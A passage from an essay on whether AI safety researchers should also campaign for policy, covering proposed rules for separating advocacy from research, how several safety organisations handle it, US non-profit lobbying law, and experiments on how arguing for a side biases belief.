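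Neither speaker thought Conjecture was a good model of openness. Jimenez said the company often left out information knowing that this would mislead people. Habryka said Alfour had once pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI because they would harm relations with AI companies. When they later discussed it, Alfour said he had mainly wanted the insults removed. Habryka didn't consider the comments insults, and compared deleting them to asking a journal to skip peer review. These accounts suggest that the norm is hard to follow even for the people who propose it, though they don't make Conjecture's argument wrong.

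Habryka and Jimenez also found candour difficult. They discussed publishing a detailed account of the movement's people and plans in Washington, but Habryka had promised to keep too much of the relevant information secret, and he expected naming names to make him many enemies. Jimenez shared that fear and worried that such an account could make good plans harder to carry out. Jimenez also didn't want researchers to have to post their beliefs around the clock, because they needed time to do their work.

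### Too many researchers?

Jason Green-Lowe makes a more direct case for advocacy. He led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that promoted AI safety legislation until its main funders withdrew. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a seven-post series from 2025, he argues that the field has about three AI governance researchers for every advocate and that this ratio should be reversed.

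Green-Lowe reached this figure by going through the public websites of organisations working on AI governance in the United States, with some help from LinkedIn. He classified people by job title, counting a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate, and divided managers and support staff according to what their organisations did. He left out technical alignment researchers, government employees, and recruitment and fundraising staff. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 to one.

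He relied on quick judgements and did not publish the list of names, so the figure is approximate. He also left out his own ten staff, partly because he thought they would all very likely need jobs in other fields soon. Counting all ten as advocates would have made the ratio about 3.1 to one. The count predates the election spending of 2026, so the balance may have changed since.

Green-Lowe wants more advocates because he thinks research only helps if someone uses it. He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site, where one surveyor can help a thousand carpenters but five can't do much for a single carpenter. He found that many congressional offices lacked basic knowledge. At least five were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers, and an official in another asked for help explaining what a data centre was. A conversation could fill these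 gaps in a way that more research would not.

In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, the fourth post, Green-Lowe argues that the field already knows enough to act. He supports modest measures, such as making companies get a second opinion before they deploy their most expensive models, and thinks almost any such measure would be better than none. He estimates that his group's stricter proposals would cost the industry about $1 billion a year. He also warns that if experts say nothing for years and a disaster follows, people will ask why they kept quiet and suspect a conspiracy. Habryka had a similar fear, but about hidden connections rather than withheld warnings.

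This is a good answer to people who want to wait for certainty before supporting any regulation. It is a weaker argument for a pause, which would do far more harm if it turned out to be a mistake. Miles could support whistleblower protection and still think a pause has a 20 per cent chance of making things worse.

Some commenters doubted that advocacy was as safe as Green-Lowe suggested. One argued that the field had already created Republican opposition by working with the Biden administration on its AI policies, even though advocates had kept to technical solutions. Green-Lowe replied that Republican opposition might not last, and that advocates should have made sure they had support from both parties. This is reasonable, but he concedes that experienced people can make serious political mistakes without being rude or incompetent.

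Another commenter thought the field should fund both kinds of work, since people who are good at AI research are rarely also good at politics. Green-Lowe replied that he had no complaint about technical research and was comparing advocacy only with governance research, and the commenter agreed. Someone else cited *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that the US vice president read, as proof that careful research can persuade powerful people. Green-Lowe considered it an advocacy document with the research placed behind it. Both descriptions seem fair, and the scenario would probably have been less persuasive without the research.

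In replies on another forum, Green-Lowe accepted that a field should propose five or ten times as many policy ideas as it turns into draft laws. He objected to spending five or ten times as much effort on the proposals, because drafting a law is harder. He also said that donors had told him other groups were more cost-effective than his but had not explained how they measured this. Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in the question, since his group had just lost its funding, but the donors' silence made their side of the disagreement impossible to assess.

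Green-Lowe's argument supports advocacy more strongly than the others do, but it mostly supports advocacy by people who do it full-time. He thinks people who spend only a few hours a week on advocacy have less chance to become good at it. He would like many governance researchers to change careers, and he wants the rest to choose topics that advocates can use. With the second request, he is openly asking for advocacy to influence research. That could be harmless if researchers only drafted laws that advocates had asked for. But a field that chose all its topics this way would have little reason to study whether its favourite policies might fail, and Green-Lowe does not explain who would do that work.

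## The case for separating the two, and how the rules would work

Under separation, some people campaign, while researchers have the job of finding out whether the campaigners are wrong. The rules let researchers pass their findings to campaigners, but allow as little as possible to pass from campaigners to researchers.

People who disagree about campaigning could accept much of this. Habryka feared a community in which everyone campaigns, and Elmore thinks most advocates will be people who couldn't do the technical work anyway. But the LessWrong moderator who asked for an advocacy arm didn't say what its rules should be. A simple way to work them out is to follow a study from first idea to press coverage and ask how a campaign could influence it at each stage.

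### Seven ways a campaign could influence research

A campaign can influence research as early as the choice of questions. A group that wants a pause in AI development has much more use for a study of how governments could verify one than for a study of whether it would move the work to less careful countries. If campaigners help choose the questions, the field's output can be one-sided even when every paper is honest. To prevent this, researchers would choose their own topics, and campaigners could suggest questions but not veto any. The field would then do some research that nobody uses, which is Green-Lowe's complaint. It could limit the waste by taking up many of the suggestions while reserving part of the budget for studies that might embarrass the campaign.

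Advocacy can also lead to selective reporting. An organisation that has told legislators that AI models deceive their testers has a reason to withhold the results of an experiment in which they didn't. The best protection is to publish the study plan, with a promise to report the outcome either way, before anyone knows the result. Campaigners would see the paper when everyone else does, so they would sometimes have to answer questions about a damaging result unprepared.

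Safety researchers occasionally have a good reason not to publish, for instance when a method would help someone build a weapon, but an organisation could use this as an excuse to withhold other results. Navaie proposes that such cases be decided by a committee made up of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert. The committee would publicly record what kind of material it was withholding, why, and when it would reconsider. The process would take time, and a small organisation may struggle to find the outside members.

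The choice of headline can also change what readers take from a result. METR (2025) described an example from a randomised trial it had run, in which experienced software developers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools than when they couldn't. Many of METR's researchers think AI is advancing quickly and worry that the world isn't ready for it, so the result didn't fit their views. They considered building the main chart around the finding that developers had overestimated how much AI helped them. The evidence for that finding was stronger, since the confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero. But they were confident that the slowdown was real in this group, and they knew that playing it down would mislead people if METR's researchers were overestimating AI. The chart's title therefore reported the slowdown, with as much context as they could fit in.

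METR had no campaign to protect, but its staff still had the option of a headline that better suited their views. A campaign would add to the pressure to choose such a headline, so under separation, people with no campaign duties would write the title and summary and make the main chart. They would lose some attention as a result. METR generally puts accuracy first even when that means losing influence, though it thinks there can be a place for "advocacy-shaped" communication.

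Career incentives can have the same effect even if no one changes a draft. If managers promote the researchers whose papers help to pass laws, researchers will learn which results help. Under its rules for working with AI companies, Apollo Research refuses work where the payment depends on the outcome, and it takes people off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated. A research group with an advocacy arm could likewise ban bonuses and promotions that depend on whether a result helped the campaign. Managers would lose an easy measure of impact and have to judge the quality of the research instead, which is slower and easier to dispute.

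A donor who pays for both the research and the campaign can influence the research without asking for anything, because the researchers know what the donor hopes to hear and when the grant ends. Long, unconditional grants from several donors who disagree with one another would help, as would publishing the donors' names and the amounts they give. METR is stricter about AI companies. It takes no money from them, although it uses free access to their models, and it can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. METR can afford to refuse this money because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Most organisations in the field would find it much harder to turn money away.

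Epoch AI, a non-profit that collects data on AI progress, publishes a list of its larger donations. The listed grants from Coefficient Giving total about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026, and no other donor on the list has given nearly as much. Publishing the list lets readers see how much Epoch depends on one funder, but it doesn't reduce that dependence.

Most of these rules can become ineffective if the same people lead both research and advocacy. Someone who decides which studies get staff and which bills to support can't forget one decision while making the other. Separate directors and boards would solve this, but they cost money, and an organisation with five employees can hardly split in two.

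Friendship is the hardest influence to control. No sensible rule can stop researchers and campaigners from being friends, especially in such a close-knit field. A researcher may hesitate to publish something that would hurt a friend's campaign, even if the two have different employers and donors. Organisations can ask people to disclose close ties, but many would resent it, and some of Jimenez's acquaintances in Washington had asked for help hiding their friendships. Organisations can also choose reviewers from outside the circle, though these reviewers may know less about the subject. Outsiders can check whether a promised paper appeared, but they can't find out why a researcher never proposed a study.

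### What organisations do now

The Center for AI Safety, a charity, has what looks most like an advocacy arm, a separate organisation called the CAIS Action Fund that promotes legislation. But the charity also does advocacy itself, which according to its *About us* page includes raising public awareness of AI risks and advising industry leaders. The arrangement separates lobbying from research but leaves much of the persuasion with the researchers.

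The two organisations have also shared a leader. Dan Hendrycks is the charity's executive director and research director, and the Action Fund's 2023 tax filing, reproduced on the website Intellispect, lists him as its unpaid president, working five hours a week. Varun Krovi, a former congressional chief of staff, worked there full-time and is the only person on the fund's *Action Fund Team* page. So other people did the daily lobbying, but the head of research also presided over the campaign. The filing covers only the fund's first months, and the arrangement may have changed since.

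Separation has let the charity and the fund present themselves differently. In 2023 the CAIS Action Fund's stated purpose was to promote policies that reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI, the charity's own phrase. The fund now describes its purpose as maintaining American leadership in AI and protecting against threats to national security, and one of its priorities is American chip manufacturing. An advantage of separation is that the charity's researchers don't have to defend this message in their papers. But an official who hears only the fund's version may not learn that the same people worry about extinction. Jimenez had a similar concern about officials who hear mainly about terrorists.

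The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does both research and advocacy. In 2024 it began to put policy, communications and governance research ahead of technical alignment research. Its stated objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Research and communications had different managers, according to Stewart, a member of the communications team. But MIRI reported that its governance researchers had started asking the communications writers to help them finish papers, "with good results". *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* listed the governance team's work alongside a book and its launch campaign as things that earlier donations had paid for.

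The writers may only have made the papers clearer, which would also make them easier to criticise. Still, people whose job was to win support for a shutdown were helping to word governance research. To its credit, MIRI is candid, and its strategy makes clear that it isn't neutral. Its papers are a reasonable source on how a shutdown might work, but a poor one for an independent judgement on whether to have one.

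Epoch AI's main rule is that, as an organisation, it doesn't lobby or recommend policies, though it will describe a policy's consequences. It gives the example of a law that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Epoch might estimate how many developers the law would affect, and point out that the threshold would have to rise over time to keep that number small.

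Staff can still give their own opinions. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, writes that Epoch encourages this and that staff are split over whether advancing AI will be good for society. One of Epoch's founders left to start Apollo Research, and another left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, a company that wants to help AI automate people's jobs. This partly answers Leahy and Alfour, because nobody has to hide a belief to work at Epoch. The disagreement may also protect the research better than the ban on recommendations, since colleagues who hope for opposite results have a reason to check each other's work.

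Some think tanks have a similar rule. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published an article by Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) with a notice that Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy and that the views are the authors' own.

Staying neutral on policy doesn't remove other conflicts of interest. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematical ability, and Epoch disclosed the funding only to contributors who asked. Sevilla called this a mistake and promised to tell all contributors in future. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies, so it gains financially if the industry does well.

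METR gives itself more freedom on policy. It employs policy staff, and in March 2025 it sent the White House's science office suggested priorities for the government's AI plan. It doesn't promise to stay silent about what governments should do, and relies instead on its conflict-of-interest rules and its preference for accuracy.

The International AI Safety Report has one of the strictest rules. Like the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, it doesn't recommend particular policies. Governments commissioned this survey of the evidence after a summit in 2023. Around a hundred experts contribute to it, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. The rule applies only to the document, so its writers can campaign elsewhere. Bengio, for example, signed the March 2023 letter that asked for a pause. The rule lets experts who disagree about a pause work on the same chapter,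 and it lets governments that oppose one support the project. But readers don't learn from the report what the experts think should happen, and the writers still have to decide which risks get the most space.

Other researchers avoid campaigns without any written rule. But in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and public interest in AI risk had surged, PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, asked everyone who worked in AI safety to spend the next few days on policy and media outreach, in *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*. A few days would probably do little harm to anyone's research, but campaigners can nearly always find an urgent reason to ask again.

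In a separate discussion, Fournes said that people like Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle-ground position, and that this hides some of PauseAI's support. Fournes was responding to an unfavourable comparison between PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, so this explanation was convenient, and Bengio may have other reasons. A researcher can keep away from a group without hiding their beliefs, as long as they answer honestly when asked about a pause. They also give up very little by doing so. But outsiders can't tell how much distance there is or notice when it disappears.

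### What the law separates

American tax law already divides non-profits into types, and the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund are of different types. The Center falls under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and the Action Fund falls under section 501(c)(4) (Center for AI Safety, 2025).

A 501(c)(3) is a charity, and its donors can usually deduct their gifts from their taxable income. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) explains that charities may not take part in election campaigns. Most may lobby within limits, but a regulation that FindLaw reproduces forbids any lobbying spending by private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company. A 501(c)(4) is a social welfare organisation, and gifts to it usually aren't deductible. According to the Congressional Research Service (2010), it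 may lobby as much as it likes, and it may take part in elections as long as this isn't its main activity.

A charity can ask the tax authority, the IRS, to judge its lobbying by a formula, which lawyers call making the 501(h) election. The more the charity spends on its charitable purposes, the more it may spend on lobbying, but the percentage falls in steps. A charity that spends $5 million a year gets this allowance:

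| Part of the charity's spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $3,500,000 | 5% | $175,000 |
| Total: $5,000,000 | 8% overall | $400,000 |

The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the same result with a simpler formula, $225,000 plus 5 per cent of spending above $1.5 million. The allowance reaches its maximum of $1 million when a charity spends $17 million.

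Political Law Briefing (2026) adds that at most a quarter of the allowance may go on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press for or against legislation. The charity in the example could therefore spend all $400,000 on lobbying legislators directly, or $300,000 on direct lobbying and $100,000 on grassroots lobbying. If it spent $500,000 in total, it would owe $25,000, a 25 per cent tax on the extra $100,000. If it spent too much over a four-year period, it could lose its tax exemption.

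These rules limit lobbying, and most persuasion isn't lobbying. The same charity could spend much more than $400,000 on films, speeches and articles about the dangers of AI, as long as they didn't push for specific legislation or support a candidate. MIRI, whose stated objective is a worldwide shutdown, is a 501(c)(3). The law doesn't stop a 501(c)(4) from doing research either, and the Action Fund's 2023 filing listed research on AI safety and policy among its main programmes. A donor can learn from an organisation's legal form how a gift will be taxed, but almost nothing about how the organisation decides what is true, so the legal distinction can't protect a research community's epistemic norms.

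Separation can even hide one way that advocacy feeds back into research, because a 501(c)(4) doesn't have to disclose its donors to the public. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action, which wants more transparency from AI companies, for passing at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs. If one of those donors also paid for research, readers of the research might never find out. Leaders are easier to identify, because non-profits have to publish tax filings that name their officers. Those filings show that Hendrycks presided over the Action Fund.

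### Checking the research instead

Separating advocacy from research is meant to keep a campaign's motives from influencing the research. The epistemic code that Navaie proposed in July 2026 does little about motives and instead relies on checks of the research itself.

The code has eight principles. Researchers would publish their plans in advance and release their software and data. They would report failures as well as successes, name their funders and conflicts of interest, and claim no more than their evidence supports. For any major safety claim, they would commission at least one hostile replication, in which an independent team repeats the work and tries to prove it wrong. They would maintain stable, available versions of their data and models, publish the results of attempts to break their findings, and keep a list of what remained uncertain. They would label speculation clearly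 and explain which decisions a result could support.

Navaie would ask more of researchers when more depends on their work. An early idea would need a clear label, a disclosure of conflicts and a simple list of uncertainties. A claim used to justify releasing a model or adopting a policy would have to meet all eight principles, unless publishing something would be dangerous. Most of the findings an advocacy arm wants to use would have to meet this standard, because campaigns try to change policy. A lottery would choose which important claims went to outside checkers, so that organisations couldn't volunteer only the results most likely to pass. Researchers would also have to disclose any special access to a company's models, since an outside team without that access can't fully repeat the work.

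Checking has an advantage over separation because it doesn't require anyone to know where a bias came from. A hostile replication can catch an error whether the researcher wanted to please a campaign, an employer or a friend, or simply wanted the result to be true. Checking would also be fairer to groups that openly take a position. If a claim in one of MIRI's papers survived a serious attempt to refute it, readers could rely on it even though a communications writer had helped with the prose.

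But the code does little about the choice of questions. A hundred papers on how to enforce a pause could all comply with it while nobody studied the harm a pause might do. The code also applies only to what researchers publish, so a campaign could still quote a sound paper misleadingly. The two approaches work better together, because the code is better at catching false claims and separation is better at protecting the choice of topics and the decision to publish.

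The field does very little of this checking now. None of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot cited an independent check, though with so small a sample the true share could be as high as about 28 per cent. Navaie also scored eight influential alignment papers from four research areas, and every area scored zero for full reporting and for keeping a structured account of uncertainty. Navaie describes independent verification as close to zero everywhere, but the published scores give three of the four areas partial credit for it. The eight papers weren't a random sample, and one person did most of the scoring, so the exercise mainly shows that people can apply the code. Nobody has yet tested whether papers that follow it are more accurate.

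Cost is another obstacle, because a laboratory that pays for hostile replications while its rivals don't will publish more slowly and gain little in return. Navaie therefore wants conferences, funders and regulators to require the checks of everyone, and suggests that funders spend 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets on trying to refute prominent claims. Campaigners have a similar problem, since a group that waits for a replication may miss the vote it hoped to influence or lose press coverage to a less careful group.

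### Objections to separation

Two organisations with the same donors and the same president may be only formally separate. A president who wants a law passed still wants it when deciding which research to do, and a funder who pays for a campaign will probably hope the research supports that campaign.

Supporters of separation can answer that the rules limit what people do, regardless of what they want. A promise to publish a study whatever it finds restrains a director who hopes for a particular result, provided that outsiders know about the promise and can check whether the study was published. Registered study plans and publicly disclosed donations are therefore worth much more than a private assurance that the research team is independent. The cases of stock analysts, OpenAI's economists and Palisade Research all provide evidence on whether such rules survive when people's careers depend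 on breaking them.

Another critic thinks researchers shouldn't aim for neutrality. The essay *Measuring is not enough anymore* discusses METR's best-known result, a graph of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In January 2026, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was this one. The writer, who had built one of the tasks in METR's tests, argues that the graph probably attracted more investment in AI and that it helps companies more than the public. The writer prefers research that takes a view on how AI should develop. For example, a test of how well people can monitor an AI system implies that developers should make their systems easier to monitor.

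The evidence of harm is thin. The essay cites a few prominent articles but doesn't estimate how much money the graph moved, and a commenter replied that AI's progress depends on computing power and training methods, regardless of what anyone plots. The writer is right that choosing what to measure is never neutral, even under a ban on policy recommendations, but separation doesn't require that kind of neutrality. Researchers can choose a topic because they think it matters for safety, as long as campaigners don't choose it for them and the researchers report whatever they find.

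Separation could also make the campaign less accurate. Advocates who can't easily ask a researcher whether a claim is fair will make more mistakes. Shlegeris thought radicals already suffered from talking mostly to people who couldn't correct them. METR writes its own short summaries partly because people who know less about a study would otherwise write them, perhaps with less care. Many readers still thought METR's graph covered all tasks, but it covered only software tasks that a computer can score.

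A better rule would let researchers check a campaign's factual claims before it published them, but wouldn't let campaigners comment on unpublished research. The researchers would need the right to disagree in public if the campaign ignored them, because otherwise they would appear to support claims they had rejected. However, checking claims would take time away from research, and a researcher who spends months helping a campaign get its facts right may start to want it to win.

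## Whether arguing for a side changes what people believe

Elmore thought that one person could switch between campaigning and careful reasoning, and Miles doubted it. Psychologists and economists have studied nearly the same question by assigning people a side to argue, usually at random, and then asking what they privately think, often with a reward for accuracy.

### How a wish affects reasoning

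Kunda's influential paper *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) distinguishes the wish to reach an accurate conclusion from the wish to reach a particular one. People who want accuracy tend to think harder and use the methods they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use the methods they consider most likely to lead to it.

Kunda proposed that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer, and accept it only if they succeed. They search their memories for supporting facts and combine them into new arguments. A student who hopes to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures. Every fact in the case may be true, and the student doesn't notice that a different hope would have brought different facts to mind. Kunda called this an "illusion of objectivity",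 a phrase borrowed from other psychologists.

If Kunda is right, people will usually accept a conclusion they dislike when the evidence is overwhelming, and bias will distort their judgment most where the evidence is sparse and mixed, as it is in AI safety. Knowing a lot about a subject doesn't protect people much, since experts have more material to build a case from.

Kunda also reviewed experiments in which people made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their judgements to others. In some of these, the expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the evidence. Telling them afterwards made no difference, even though they hadn't yet given their judgement.

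### The motorcycle case

In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues built a series of experiments around one lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Autor's lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the procedure. Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony, adapted from a real case in Texas, and each knows the other has the same pages. One plays the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each writes down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and guesses how much a real judge awarded. They then have half an hour to agree. Every five minutes without a deal costs each of them $5,000 in legal fees, which the experimenters convert into small amounts of real money. If they never agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applies.

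In a 1993 version with 160 people, the motorcyclists' idea of a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher than the drivers', and their guess at the judge's award was about $14,500 higher. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reports these figures in a comparison of earlier experiments.

In a 1995 version, Babcock and colleagues varied when people learned which side they were on. Some learned it before reading the testimony. Others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the testimony and written down what they thought was fair and what they expected the judge to award. Everyone could earn a small bonus for guessing close to the judge's award. Schwardmann and colleagues give the sample size as 94. Knowing their side from the start widened the gap between the two players' ideas of fairness by about $26,000, and the gap between their guesses by about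 $25,500. Both effects are around one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

The late learners made their estimates before they had a side, so it isn't surprising that the estimates were unbiased. They later settled more often than the people who had known their side all along, which is better evidence because it suggests that their neutral first reading still influenced them once they had something to win. According to Autor, the design rests on the hypothesis that people find it easier to slant new information than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

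Babcock and colleagues then tested a way to reduce this effect. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), they gave the same case to 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grades. In about half of the pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses of their own side's case. In those pairs, the two sides' guesses at the judge's award differed by less than $5,000 on average, compared with almost $22,000 in the other pairs. Of the pairs who listed weaknesses, 4 per cent failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the rest.

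Simply telling people about the bias did nothing to reduce it. In earlier work by the same researchers, people who had heard about the bias expected their opponents to have it but seemed to think they themselves were immune. On this evidence, an activist who has thought a lot about the dangers of activism, as Miller said he had, isn't much better protected from them.

The direction of the original result has held up better than its size, which was probably overestimated. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's side early again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller. Schwardmann and colleagues calculated that the effect on ideas of fairness fell from 1.09 standard deviations to 0.65, and the effect on guesses about the judge from 0.93 to 0.39. Hippel and Hoeppner considered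 the replication a success, though their own Bayesian analysis gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect.

### An hour of argument

The motorcycle players were haggling for themselves, but a campaigner is more like a lawyer, who argues for a side in front of someone else. For *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had 391 law students act out a Supreme Court hearing about insider trading. In each group of three, one student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant and one played the judge. Afterwards, the students predicted in an anonymous survey who would win.

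Half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. The students playing judges fell in between, at 40 per cent. In most classes the students had received their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier. Spamann notes that the gap of 30 percentage points would be consistent with 70 per cent of the students not being biased at all.

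In the last two semesters, half of the students also saw a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The gap was 26 points among students who saw it and 31 among students who argued in class without seeing it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Elmore thought people could make roughly this kind of switch. The students showed little sign of making it, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the reminder.

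The students had nothing left to win by the time they answered, so Spamann prefers "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning". They may simply have had one side's arguments fresh in their minds. If so, a researcher who helps write a campaign's speeches could become biased without caring whether the campaign succeeds.

### Debaters who knew what they were doing

Students in a classroom are not experienced persuaders, and the motorcycle players earned only a few dollars or part of a grade. Schwardmann and colleagues therefore went to four international debating competitions between 2019 and 2021, two of them held online. Competitive debaters argue for or against a motion, such as a proposal that states should fund geoengineering instead of trying to cut emissions. The organisers assign the sides at random, and everyone knows this, so nobody can take an assignment as a hint about which side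 is right. The debaters then have fifteen minutes to prepare, without looking anything up.

The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries about 19 motions, once after preparation and again after the debate, which lasted about an hour. The debaters gave the probability that factual statements were true, each of which would help one side if it were. In a debate on free movement within the European Union, for instance, one statement concerned the share of British people who thought open borders did their country more harm than good. The debaters also estimated the chance that the teams arguing for the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms, so that their opinion of their own skill wouldn't affect the answer. Accurate answers to both kinds of question improved their chances of winning a cash prize. They also divided real money between a neutral charity and one connected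 with the motion.

The table gives the gap between the two sides, where a positive number means that people leaned towards the side they had to argue.

| What the debaters reported | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in factual statements | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |
| Confidence in the case for the motion | 5.9 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points |
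| Gift to a charity, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

The charity result before the debate could be due to chance, but the other five results could not plausibly be. The debaters already leaned towards their side before the speeches began, and listening to good opponents for an hour did not remove that lean. The changes between the two surveys were too small to distinguish from chance, and the apparent rise in confidence is partly because debaters were asked that question a second time only at the online competitions.

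After the online debates, the debaters could think of 3.5 arguments for the other side on average, up from 2.8. The debates also narrowed the gap between left-wing and right-wing debaters' beliefs about the facts, which suggests that argument can bring people together on a question when it isn't their job to defend one answer.

At the online competitions, the researchers asked debaters again on the second day about the facts behind all five early rounds. The gap was still about 80 per cent as large as right after the debates, even though most of the debaters had argued about something else in the meantime. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. Experienced debaters' beliefs about the facts were about half as biased as those of less experienced debaters, but their confidence was just as biased. The competitions' judges, who were experienced debaters themselves,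 predicted the bias fairly well, so the debating community showed the bias despite knowing about it.

One-sided preparation is part of the explanation. Debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and didn't allow for having searched harder for arguments on their own side. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this accounts for 14 per cent of the bias in factual beliefs and 44 per cent of the bias in confidence, so much of both biases must have other causes.

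Some self-deception may help people persuade others. There was weak evidence that debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their side got slightly better marks. A laboratory experiment in Schwardmann and van der Weele's *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) gives the idea some support. People who learned that they could earn money by convincing others of their ability became more confident in it, and greater confidence made people more persuasive. A campaign that promotes its most convincing speakers may therefore promote the people with the most inflated beliefs.

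These effects were all modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation for facts and confidence. Across all three measures, they averaged about a fifth of what laboratory studies had found. They also varied a great deal by topic. In a debate on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average, while in several other debates there was none. This variation is a good reason not to apply a figure from debates about trade unions to debates about AI.

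### Helping someone else's side

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) suggests that researchers who advise a campaign without speaking for it wouldn't entirely avoid these effects. In one of its experiments, 112 people took part in the sale of an imaginary company, some as buyers or sellers and the others as agents who advised them on what the company was worth. The agents then privately gave the experimenters their own valuation. They were paid if it came close to the one a panel of finance and accounting professors had settled on, which was $14 million. The average valuation was $17.6 million among sellers' agents and $9.8 million among buyers' agents.

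Some agents earned a fixed fee, so they gained nothing if their client did well. Their private valuations still favoured their client, and the payment method made no detectable difference. The agents knew they might be biased but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

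Another experiment varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some chatted with them first, some only exchanged paperwork and some never met them. All three groups were biased. The agents who never met their clients seemed less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance. Rules that make people disclose friendships would miss much of the problem, because working on behalf of a side seems to be enough to bias someone.

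Taking a side can bias professionals too. Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult cases and told some to imagine that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. The auditors approved the company's accounts 29 per cent of the time when they imagined working for it and 21 per cent when they imagined working for the investor. The difference is small, but the client was only imaginary. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American attorneys how likely they were to reach a goal they had set for a coming trial, and compared the answers with what happened. The attorneys were overconfident, and the more experienced ones were no better calibrated. Asking some of them to list reasons why they might fail did not help, so the remedy that worked well on business students may not work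 on people who have invested years in a side.

Moore and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that when people have to answer to an audience whose preferences they know, their judgements tend to move towards those preferences. This complicates Shlegeris's argument that a well-informed audience keeps moderates honest. Having to justify oneself to knowledgeable people does encourage careful thought, but the staff of an AI company have preferences of their own.

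### Researchers who chose their cause

Unlike debaters and law students, AI safety researchers who campaign usually do so because they already believe in the cause. Someone who was sure that AI is dangerous before joining PauseAI can't become much surer. But a campaign also relies on many smaller claims, such as that governments could verify a pause or that China would agree to one, and a new recruit may have no firm opinion about these. The debaters' bias showed up in their beliefs about incidental facts like these.

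Choosing a cause freely may also make the bias worse. In a 1959 experiment that Schwardmann and colleagues include in their comparison, Festinger and Carlsmith paid people to tell someone else that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from -5 to 5, people paid $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher than people who hadn't told anyone it was enjoyable, while people paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 is a good enough reason to say something one doesn't believe, but $1 isn't, so people paid $1 adjust their beliefs to match what they said. The experiment was small and old, but if this explanation is right, unpaid volunteers have more reason than paid lobbyists to watch for this bias in themselves.

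It also matters whether people study the evidence before or after they take a side. Researchers who studied a question for years before taking a side resemble the motorcycle players who read the testimony first, so taking a side probably won't bias their view of the older evidence. But they will already have a side when they read new papers, and in AI there is a great deal of new evidence every year. The young people Habryka worried about, who start out by persuading others, are worse off because they have a side before they have read much.

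Nobody in these experiments argued for one side for longer than a few weeks. Schwardmann and colleagues could follow their debaters for only two days, and they leave open what years of arguing for the same side would do. A long campaign might deepen the bias, but it might also give people time to run into facts that force them to change their minds.

A debating competition also differs from an advocacy arm in having as many people arguing against a motion as for it. Each side moved roughly three or four points away from the judges' more neutral view of the facts, in opposite directions, so the average barely changed. In an advocacy arm everyone argues for the same side. If they all move three or four points the same way, so does the average, and colleagues who would normally notice the error share it. But a shift of that size would seldom turn an opponent of a pause into a supporter. The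 experiments justify some caution about what campaigning does to a researcher's private beliefs, but not Habryka's fear of a community that goes insane, which depends more on how people influence one another.

### How true reports can mislead

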